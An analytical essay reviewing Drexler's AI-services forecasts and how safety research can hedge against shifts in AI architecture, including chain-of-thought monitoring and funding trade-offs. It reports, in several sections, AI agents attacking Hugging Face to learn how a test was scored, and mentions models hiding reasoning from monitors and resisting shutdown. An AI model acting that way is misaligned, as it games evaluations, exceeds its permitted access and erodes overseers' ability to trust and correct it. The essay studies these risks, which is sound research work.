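3. If it finds a close match, a development service adapts it. Otherwise, the development service chooses a network design, collects data and trains a new system.
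4. Further services test the result and look for faults.
5. After release, a monitoring service pools experience from every hospital, and the development service uses it to train the next version.

For step 2, Drexler pictured all possible tasks as points in a space, with each service covering a region like a tile. A network could represent tasks and services as vectors and measure how closely they point in the same direction:

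similarity(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

In a made-up example with two dimensions, blood chemistry and image reading, the hospital's task might be (0.9, 0.1). A service that detects anaemia from blood tests, at (0.8, 0.2), has a similarity of 0.99 to the task, while one that finds tumours in scans, at (0.4, 0.9), has a similarity of 0.50. Real systems use up to thousands of dimensions. Drexler noted that an algorithm could already search over ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor.

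He applied the same idea to AI research. If AI can gradually automate any human task, it can gradually automate the tasks in AI research, such as designing networks, choosing training data and running tests. AI would then speed up its own development without any one system modifying itself.

### Forecasts, possibilities and advice

Drexler wrote in §4 that the model both describes AI development and recommends a way of doing it. In §13.5 he claimed that services could match a general agent without losing efficiency or generality, and in §4.5 he suggested that guidelines should ask developers to keep to the model. The first is a claim about what is possible and the second is advice, so neither becomes false if developers do something else.

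Some sentences combine a forecast with a possibility. In §29.3 Drexler wrote that broad superintelligent services "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent agents. If agents came first, the words in brackets could still be true, so nobody can score the sentence as it stands. In §12.10 he thought people would probably build AGI unless someone actively prevented them.

Six of his expectations are definite enough to test.

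| Forecast | Sections | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People automate AI research piece by piece, before any self-redesigning agent exists | 1.4–1.5, 10.2–10.5 | AI takes over more research tasks while people direct the whole | One agent redesigns itself and overtakes ordinary research |
| Broad ability comes from combining separately trained, specialised systems | 17.3–17.5, 38.5, 39.2 | The most capable products join many specialised networks | One network trained across most tasks beats the specialists |
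| Developers have little practical reason to build general agents | 12.1–12.3 | Customers mostly pay for systems made for one task | Companies compete to build agents for open-ended work |
| Services do limited tasks with limited time and resources | II.7, 9.4 | Runs have a defined result, a budget and an end | Systems run indefinitely towards open-ended goals |
| Developers train centrally on pooled experience and release fixed versions | I.6, 2.4, 16 | Customers receive the same tested version | Each copy keeps changing its own weights in use |
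| People keep strategic decisions | 27.4–27.7 | AI suggests options and people choose | Leaders hand over the choice of goals and strategy |

The verdicts depend partly on how one counts services. If a company uses one general model to translate a contract, write a program and criticise a plan, one could count that as three services or as one system with three jobs.

| Forecast | One model in many roles counts as many services | Only separately built systems count |
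|---|---|---|
| AI research automated piece by piece | Right so far | Half right: gradual, but general models do much of it |
| Broad ability from specialised systems | Partly right | Wrong |
| Little reason to build general agents | Partly right | Wrong |
| Limited tasks and time | Mostly right, though the limits have loosened | The same |
| Central training, fixed versions | Mostly right | The same |
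| People keep strategic decisions | Right so far, on an easy test | The same |

Drexler was writing about AI all the way up to superintelligence, so these are verdicts on the direction of travel up to late 2026.

### How much AI research is automated

AI companies have published several measures of this, mostly about themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the share of the company's code that Claude writes. A September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision.

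That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) also reports how often people had to step in.

In a small outside test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions and asked the original researchers to judge the results (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026).

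| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude writes | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Doesn't show who decided what to build, or how useful it was |
| R&D Automation Index | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |
| Automated research intern | Reached by September 2026 | OpenAI's own measurements; over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention |
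| Kirgis and colleagues' test | Agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results | Only two case studies |

The measures are consistent with each other if AI has taken over most of the coding, some of the organising and less of the judging of what counts as a good result. Drexler predicted roughly this in §10.4, where he expected people to move from technical work to describing tasks and evaluating performance.

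The parts that people still do can hold back the whole. Suppose AI did a fraction f of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

For f = 0.26, research would go 1.35 times as fast, and for f = 0.8, five times as fast. These numbers are only illustrations, because Anthropic's percentages aren't shares of working time. But they show why gradual automation can look modest for a long time and then have a much larger effect as the last human tasks disappear.

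Drexler was less accurate about the tools. He expected "diverse, specialized" ones (§10.2), but Anthropic uses Claude, a general-purpose model that it also sells. His whole forecast could still fail. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that system took charge of designing its successors, it would be much closer to the kind of agent that Drexler thought was unnecessary for research.

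### One network for nearly everything

Drexler asked why anyone would train one system for both witty conversation and skilful driving (§17.4). He found it hard to imagine what it could mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge (§38.5). He also thought that no single network design was likely to be best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating into French (§39.2).

These predictions have proved the least accurate. By 2026 the leading developers' main products were general models that converse, translate, program, read images and use tools. Companies still build specialised systems for jobs such as driving cars or predicting protein shapes, but more often they start with a general model and adapt it to a particular use, which is the reverse of what he expected.

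Drexler's best example of specialisation, in §38.6, is a translation network with thousands of small "experts", where a managing component learned to send each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. Developers did not assign the experts their specialities. He expected the incentives for such division of labour to grow, and they did, since this design is now common in large language models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 series. But the division happens inside one network that developers train as a whole, so it doesn't give inspectors labelled parts to test separately.

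A bigger problem for the safety argument is the forecast in §9.3 that skills far from a system's task would be "reliably absent". A translation system, for example, wouldn't be able to steer a vehicle. This may well be true of a model that learned only to translate, but a company that rents a general model to translate its manuals also gets a model that can write software, including software for attacking computer networks. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests of this kind. A refusal is a weaker safeguard than an absent skill, because someone may find a way around it.

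Developers build systems that use separate calls to the same model for planning, searching and checking. If each of these roles counts as a service, Drexler was partly right. But the system's breadth of ability comes from the underlying model, and the arrangement of roles mostly determines how people use that model.

### Tools and agents

The argument about whether anyone would want general agents began well before CAIS. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people wouldn't settle for tools.

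One argument is economic. A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, which takes time. As AI gets faster and more reliable, the person contributes less and causes more of the delay, so a company that lets the system act on its own will outcompete one that doesn't.

The other argument is that agents can become more capable than tools. Getting a good answer involves many decisions, such as which data to collect, which experiment to run and when to stop thinking. A system that learns to make these decisions well will do better than one that just processes whatever it receives. On this view, even developers who only wanted a better tool would have a reason to train an agent.

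Drexler accepted a limited version of the economic argument. He expected competition to favour direct AI control where speed matters, as in missile defence and financial trading (§27.3). But he argued that military and economic competition create demand for services and don't in themselves call for an agent with open-ended goals (§12.3).

A later reader gave the counterexample of someone who wants an agent to earn money in any way it can, with hardly any supervision. A set of services could do all the productive work, but this person would still have to decide which work to do, and for them the main benefit of an agent is not having to decide.

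Gwern's second argument has held up best. o3 learned during training to test its own programs, and Brilliantov and colleagues' agent did better without a scripted search. In both cases, being able to choose what to do next made the system more capable.

The economic argument has also been mostly right so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But an agent that only processes invoices is what Drexler meant by a task-focused service, and the survey result doesn't separate such services from broader agents. People still supervise much of the longer work, as OpenAI's figures on intervention show. Agents have spread without replacing tools, and many people still ask a chatbot a question and decide for themselves what to do with the answer.

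The third forecast holds up better under Drexler's narrow definition of AGI agents as systems that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals, since nobody appears to sell one. But there was enough of the demand he doubted for leading developers to train general agents on longer and longer tasks, and those agents already have most of the planning ability that worried people about AGI.

### Time limits, training and control

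The fourth forecast was that services would do limited tasks with limited resources. Most people still use agents this way. Even Brilliantov and colleagues' agent had a clear goal and 24 hours to reach it. But the time horizons that METR measures have grown, so a single task can now cover much more work, and limiting an agent to one task per run restricts it far less than it did in 2019.

Drexler hoped that training would also keep systems focused. In §11.6 he wrote that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a limited task, apparently to learn how the task was scored. This doesn't quite contradict Drexler, because in §9.4 he ruled out only activities that are both costly and *irrelevant* to a system's objectives, and the scoring was highly relevant. But it means that giving an agent a limited task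 doesn't restrict the methods it may use to do well.

The fifth forecast has done better. In §16 Drexler used self-driving cars to explain why developers would train centrally. If a thousand cars send their experience to one place, the developer collects in a day what a single car would collect in almost three years. The developer can then test one new version and send it to every car. Anthropic and OpenAI develop language models in much the same way. They train a version centrally, release it with fixed weights and later replace it.

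Agents can still learn during a run by keeping notes or a condensed history, and some products carry memories over to later conversations. The weights stay fixed, but two copies of the same model can behave differently after a month of use. A test before release therefore covers less of the behaviour a customer eventually sees. Drexler also thought that separating development from use would protect the outside world while developers experimented, but agents in a test attacked Hugging Face.

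For the sixth forecast, Drexler reasoned that a system able to make excellent decisions could also offer a leader several excellent options. Strategic decisions usually leave time to think, so the leader would lose little by making the final choice and would avoid the risk of a system with different preferences. OpenAI's description of its research intern fits this: "people still set our research priorities".

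The forecast has faced an easy test so far, because leaders have little to gain from handing over decisions that AI doesn't clearly make better. It will also be hard to tell if the forecast starts to fail, because a manager who always approves the system's first suggestion still has formal authority, even though the system in effect makes the decisions.

### What a shared model does to the safety case

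Under Drexler's definition, one model used in many roles should count as many services, because he insisted in §3 on describing AI by what it does for a client, regardless of its internal structure. CAIS therefore still describes the market fairly well now that general models exist.

The safety argument needs the strict reading, because several of its safeguards depend on separately built systems:

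- **Missing knowledge.** A component can't pass on information it never received. Drexler relied on this in §9.4, but a general model brings a great deal of information to every role in its weights.
- **Separate tests.** Developers can test a vision component once and reuse it with confidence, as he suggested in §12.7. A general model's behaviour depends on its instructions and context, so good results in one role are weaker evidence about another.
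- **Independent critics.** He wanted different systems to check each other in §12.8. Copies of one model with different instructions are likely to share blind spots.

Developers can restore some of this by using models from several companies or by controlling what each call sees. Both cost extra, and customers who only want the service have little reason to pay for them. This is the main weakness of CAIS as a safety proposal. Drexler expected ordinary engineering to produce separate components because they worked better, so safety would take little extra effort. Now that a single general model works better, someone has to choose to add the safeguards.

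### The critics of 2019

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo agreed that AI services would outperform people in many areas before anyone built a single superhuman AI. But he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would merge into something like one agent with its own goals. He also suspected that CAIS might describe an early stage of AI well but the dangerous stage badly. In the version on his blog, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he wrote that he had discussed the model with Drexler several times and remained sceptical of many of its conclusions.

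Ngo was most right about convergence. A single model now has abilities that Drexler expected in separate services, and trained agents combine them over long tasks. It's less clear that these agents have stable goals of their own, which is the more alarming half of Ngo's prediction. His suspicion about the dangerous stage is unresolved, but the Hugging Face attack is some evidence for it, since it was carried out by general agents working together.

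Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, published a summary of Drexler's model in the same period. According to the summary, specialised services improve, then AI research becomes automated, and then AI surpasses human abilities before any single general agent does. General agents have arrived earlier in that sequence than the model suggests, while people still direct the research. The last step hasn't happened, so the summary's claim about superhuman AI remains untested.

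One early reader was more cautious and probably the most accurate. The reader welcomed the challenge to the idea of a single all-powerful agent, but thought too many futures were possible to be very confident in one built on AI services.

### Drexler's own account

Drexler went through the report section by section in 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. He thought the abstract model still fitted quite well, but admitted that language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, and now saw that one general technology could provide many of them. In his view, generality made specialisation easier, because a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role.

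He made two larger concessions. He accepted that general agents might be more directly within reach than he had thought, and that their development seemed likely even though services reduced their value. He also accepted that language models significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument in §13 that building a general agent would be needlessly complicated. But he still knew of no persuasive case that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer than a well-designed group of task-focused ones.

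One of his reassurances from 2023 soon became outdated. He thought there was less reason for concern about extensive reinforcement learning in human-like environments because language models had learned about the world mainly from text, without acting in it. But text-trained models were good starting points for training agents, and developers went on to use reinforcement learning extensively.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of essays, Drexler describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". He argues that people can steer even superintelligent abilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. This argument is more about what is possible than his 2019 forecasts were, and it is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on developers building separate services by default. People could choose to use general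 models this way if they accepted the drawbacks.

### Patchwork AGI

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived part of the 2019 picture of AI services in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argued that alignment research had concentrated too much on a single AGI, and that general ability might first appear when agents with complementary skills and tools coordinate, even if no agent is general enough alone. They called this *patchwork AGI*.

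In both proposals, general ability belongs to a collection of AI systems, but Tomašev and colleagues start from agents that can communicate, delegate and trade. Nobody has to design the collection as a whole. A company's purchasing agent might hire a research agent, which pays a third agent for data, and the resulting group could do things that none of the three developers had tested.

Their safety proposal therefore concerns the interactions between agents. They suggest running such agents in controlled markets, partly or wholly closed off from the outside economy, with records of the agents' actions, lasting reputations and human oversight. Testing each agent separately wouldn't be enough, just as inspecting each employee wouldn't reveal every problem in a company.

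The broader the best single model is, the less a patchwork of specialised models can add. Suppose there are 100 kinds of office work. Four specialists that each cover a different 25 can together do all of them. If one general model already covers 90, specialists can add at most ten. The trend towards broader models therefore leaves less room for general ability to appear in a group of models before it appears in a single one.

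A patchwork of specialist models might still do routine work more cheaply than a single general model, just as a small, cheap model was the best choice for Meyerson and colleagues' million-move puzzle. If so, the economy could come to rely on large groups of agents even after single general models exist.

We can't tell from Moonshot's swarm whether different agents become more general by working together, because its subagents are copies of one model without complementary abilities. A fair test would compare a mixed group with its best member on the same broad range of unfamiliar tasks, with the same budget.

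Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group, though no one had designed them to. A developer who evaluates only one agent at a time could miss that kind of behaviour, and this is a safety concern whether or not the group is more intelligent than its best member.

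## Hedging safety research against changes in how AI is built

Ought, Conjecture and Drexler all planned for AI made of separate parts, but the leading developers built general agents. A safety programme can fail this way even if its research is sound. Even perfectly reliable question trees wouldn't make an agent safe if it chose its own steps without using a tree.

Researchers who study today's AI run the same risk, because the next generation may work differently. They can reduce it by choosing work that would still be useful if that happens, and by dividing their effort among more than one kind of AI.

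### What survives a change of architecture

How much a programme loses depends on what it has produced.

| Output | Example | What keeps it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A judge should assess a step without seeing how things turned out | Someone still faces the same problem |
| Measurement | The accuracy a model loses when each subquestion gets its own call | Someone repeats the test on newer models |
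| Reusable tool | A program that checks mathematical proofs | New systems can produce its input |
| Whole system | Conjecture's programming language, CTAC | Developers adopt it in place of what they use now |

Ideas need the least hedging. Arb Research's latest yearly review, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, has no entry for factored cognition or iterated amplification. But it lists MONA under two other headings and names davidad's Open Agency Architecture as related to "guaranteed-safe AI". Under brain-like AI, it lists "Against RL" by Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought.

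A good method of measurement can remain useful even though individual results go out of date quickly. METR's time horizon metric has remained useful through several changes in agent design because it tests the whole agent, though its tasks are now too short for the strongest models.

ARIA made roughly this distinction in its programme when it moved money from machine learning to mathematical tools, which work no matter what kind of AI writes the proof.

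Researchers have some choice about what kind of output they produce. Conjecture, for example, could have written a library for an existing programming language instead of creating its own language.

### A bet with numbers

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two programmes. The specialised one would make a particular architecture safe, while the general one works on problems that almost any advanced AI would have. The benefits are in made-up units:

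| Programme | The specialised programme's architecture wins | Another architecture wins |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 1 |
| General | 4 | 4 |

If p is the probability that the specialised programme's architecture wins, its expected benefit is

10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

The specialised programme is worth more than 4 on average only if p is above one third. At p = 0.2, it is worth 2.8, so the funder should choose the general programme.

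The 1 in the table is the value of the ideas, measurements and tools that remain useful if the architecture isn't adopted. If the researchers made enough of their work reusable to raise that value to 3, the expected benefit would be 3 + 7p, and the specialised programme would be the better bet when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. Researchers who doubt that their architecture will win can therefore make the programme a much better bet by publishing parts that other people can use.

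So far the funder has had to choose one programme. In practice, the first few people on a neglected problem often achieve more per person than the hundredth. Suppose benefits grow with the square root of the money, so that a quarter of the budget buys half the benefit, and that the two programmes' benefits add up. If the specialised programme gets a share x of the budget, the total expected benefit is

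(1 + 9p)√x + 4√(1 − x)

and the best share is

x = (1 + 9p)² / ((1 + 9p)² + 16)

| Probability that the architecture wins | Best choice if only one programme gets money | Best share for the specialised programme with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | General | 18% |
| 20% | General | 33% |
| One third | Either | 50% |
| 50% | Specialised | 65% |

At p = 0.2, the specialised programme loses clearly as an all-or-nothing choice, but it should still get a third of the money.

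### When the bets fail together

Spreading money over several programmes helps less if they all depend on the same condition. Suppose a funder backs three specialised programmes, each with a 20% chance of fitting the AI that developers end up building. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one programme fits is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If all three depend on the same condition, the probability is 20%. The average number of successes is 0.6 in both cases, so the difference matters most when one success would be enough.

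Factored cognition, AI services and cognitive emulation were closer to the second case. Their designs differed a lot, but all three needed systems built from separate parts to compete with end-to-end training. A funder who backed all three would have had little protection if such systems could not compete.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examine whether alignment techniques that developers might use together fail in the same conditions. If they do, combining them adds little protection, as with the critics in an open agency.

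Dung and Mai compared seven techniques on seven conditions that could make a technique fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Three techniques that fit easily into current training shared nearly all their weaknesses. One trains a model on ratings from people, the second on ratings from another AI, and the third on supervision by something weaker than the model.

Iterated amplification and "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals, had the fewest weaknesses. However, both would probably reduce performance so much, or need so much human labour, that companies wouldn't use them. Since they share this weakness, which is the most important one, backing both gives little protection against it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue them, because such projects face less pressure to keep up with competitors.

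The scoring is exploratory and not always consistent. For example, the table shows iterated amplification as having no problems with deception or collusion, but according to the text, AIs working on separate subtasks may be prone to both.

### Keeping the option to switch

A funder can also wait for more information. Suppose the funder in the example spends 10% of the budget on keeping the specialised know-how alive. The other 90% goes to whichever programme turns out to fit, once it's clear which architecture is winning. With p = 0.2 and benefits in proportion to the money, the expected benefit is

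0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3.6 = 4.68

This is better than the 4 from putting everything into the general programme. But if the news comes too late to move the money, the funder gets only 3.6. Keeping the option is worthwhile only if the chance of finding out in time is above about 37%.

Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. If AI systems started to resist being shut down, developers would benefit from having a different training method ready. But keeping a method in reserve depends largely on keeping people who know how to use it, and they tend to move on, as MONA's core team did.

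### Which AI to prepare for

In 2016 Christiano argued for alignment research on *prosaic* AI, meaning advanced AI built with existing methods, mainly learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power, and without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance that advanced AI would be built this way at more than 10%. He argued that researchers could start work immediately, and he expected other kinds of advanced AI to use many of the same techniques. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work would be about ten times as important if advanced AI arrived within 15 years, and he thought a prosaic design was more likely in that case.

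One objection was that too many details were still unknown. Christiano answered that knowing them in advance could speed up the work by at most

1 / (probability of the most likely possibility)

If the most likely AI design has a 25% chance of being used, researchers who base their work on it will be right one time in four. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make them at most four times as productive.

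Christiano's broad forecast has held up well, since developers got from text predictors to today's agents mostly by scaling up and combining known methods. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also offers some support for working on existing systems, reporting that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, though alignment isn't improving fast enough for the higher stakes. But although Christiano designed iterated amplification for prosaic AI, the general kind that developers went on to build, Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained with it.

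Steven Byrnes, who criticised the idea behind MONA, is preparing for a different kind of AI. In *My AGI safety research*, he argues that human intelligence depends on a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks this algorithm is more powerful than language models, and that someone will eventually work out how it works or reinvent something like it. Methods such as reading a chain of thought might then be little use.

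Programmers of such an AI would have to write a *reward function*, the code that determines what the system finds rewarding. According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the wrong function would produce an AI that doesn't care about human welfare, and nobody knows what the right one is. Byrnes spent much of 2024 studying how drives such as compassion might work in the brain. In 2025, he found applying this work to alignment much harder, and in *My AGI safety research* he compares the effort to "laboriously wading through mud".

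Byrnes's work may be less specialised than it sounds. In *"Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" series just finished*, he writes that the aspects of brain-like AI that matter for safety share a lot with an existing type of reinforcement learning. In that type, one component chooses actions, another estimates how good they are, and the system plans with a learned model of the world. Developers also have to choose rewards for today's agents, so research on reward functions could be useful even if nobody copies the brain. In the example, his programme might keep 3 units rather than 1.

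*My research agenda and work* proposes a middle course between these two policies, which is to predict how developers will extend language models and plan how to align the resulting systems. The most important additions might be continuous learning and a better ability for the system to control its own thinking. The agenda acknowledges that brain-like AI could overtake these extended language models.

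Other researchers have tried to influence which architecture becomes dominant. Ought argued for pushing process-based training before outcome-based systems became entrenched, and Conjecture hoped that governments would hold back its competitors. In the example, raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.9 to the specialised programme's expected benefit but leaves it below the general programme's. The true gain could be much larger if the favoured architecture is also safer for everyone, because the benefit would then extend far beyond saving one research programme.

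Every developer who would do better with the other architecture has a reason to resist this policy. Christiano warned in 2016 that if everyone agreed to use only weakened AI, a few who broke the agreement might quickly overtake the rest. The policy therefore needs either a competitive architecture or enforceable rules.

### Where researchers work now

Arb Research estimates how many people work on each approach, in full-time equivalents. The figures below cover December 2024 to November 2025.

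| Approach | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Adjusting current models to behave better ("iterative alignment") | Over 500 |
| Reverse-engineering what happens inside networks | 100–200 |
| Monitoring chains of thought | 10–100 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI, including davidad's line of work | 10–100 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| Methods meant to survive a change in the underlying computing technology | 1–10 |
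| Brain-like AI | 1–5 |

These numbers are rough guesses by non-specialists who spent about two hours on each entry. Many people work on more than one approach, so the numbers can't be added up to get a total. Conjecture's cognitive software appears only in a list of projects with no known public output that year.

At least 100 times as many people adjust current models as work on brain-like AI. Companies adjust their models partly to make them more useful to customers, so this ratio doesn't mean that the field considers brain-like AI 100 times less likely. Safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five companies Arb Research compares, so commercial priorities probably influence the ratio a lot.

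If a field's benefits grow with the square root of its number of researchers, one more person achieves ten times as much in a field of five as in an equally important field of 500. An extra researcher on brain-like AI would then be worth adding even if the topic mattered only a tenth as much. This assumes a suitable person is available, and finding one may be the harder part.

### Whether trouble led to a switch

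In 2022 Ought predicted that after trouble with early advanced AI, people would "likely switch" to supervising process for the most important uses, if the know-how existed by then.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test scored them. This fits Ought's diagnosis fairly well.

By September, OpenAI was monitoring all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use. Drexler's open agency also includes a separate monitor, but OpenAI's monitoring only adds a check on a single agent that still chooses its own steps, so it isn't a move towards compositional design.

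However, the forecast's condition mostly wasn't met. MONA's tests with language models covered two-step tasks. Ought's developers had needed the correct answers to improve how they split questions, and Conjecture was winding down. In August 2026, a developer who wanted to replace a capable hacking agent with a process-based system would probably have found no working example to copy.

So the attack doesn't refute Ought's forecast, because two months is a short time to redesign a leading model and Ought predicted a switch only for the highest-stakes uses. It also doesn't support the claim that know-how would be enough. Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 without its private reasoning, which suggests that developers would also have to accept worse performance. ARIA's security software comes closest to the switch Ought predicted, because people can require a machine-checked proof for a firewall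 without changing how developers train the AI that writes it.

### Today's equivalent bets

Current safety research also depends on assumptions about how AI will work. Some of them could fail soon.

| Bet | What has to stay true | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's chain of thought | Hard tasks require written reasoning, and the text reveals bad intentions | Models do longer tasks without writing, or leave things out when told to |
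| Reading a network's internals | Tools for one design also work on the next | Researchers have to start again with each new design |
| Adjusting models with feedback | People or other models can judge the output, and good behaviour carries over to new situations | Models behave well in tests and badly in use |
| Testing a model before release | The released model stays much the same | Copies keep learning and drift apart |

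The bet on readable reasoning most resembles Ought's, and Astra already shows both signs of failure. Wider use of latent reasoning would weaken the bet further. Arb Research's list of critiques includes papers reporting that reasoning models' chains of thought don't always match their actual reasoning and are sometimes illegible.

Researchers can decide beforehand which result would make them switch methods. For example, they could give one monitor a model's actions and another its actions and reasoning, then compare how much misbehaviour each catches. If access to the reasoning raised the detection rate by less than five percentage points for two models in a row, they would move most of their effort to other methods. Choosing the threshold early matters more than its exact value, because a team that has spent years on a method can usually find a reason to wait for one more model.
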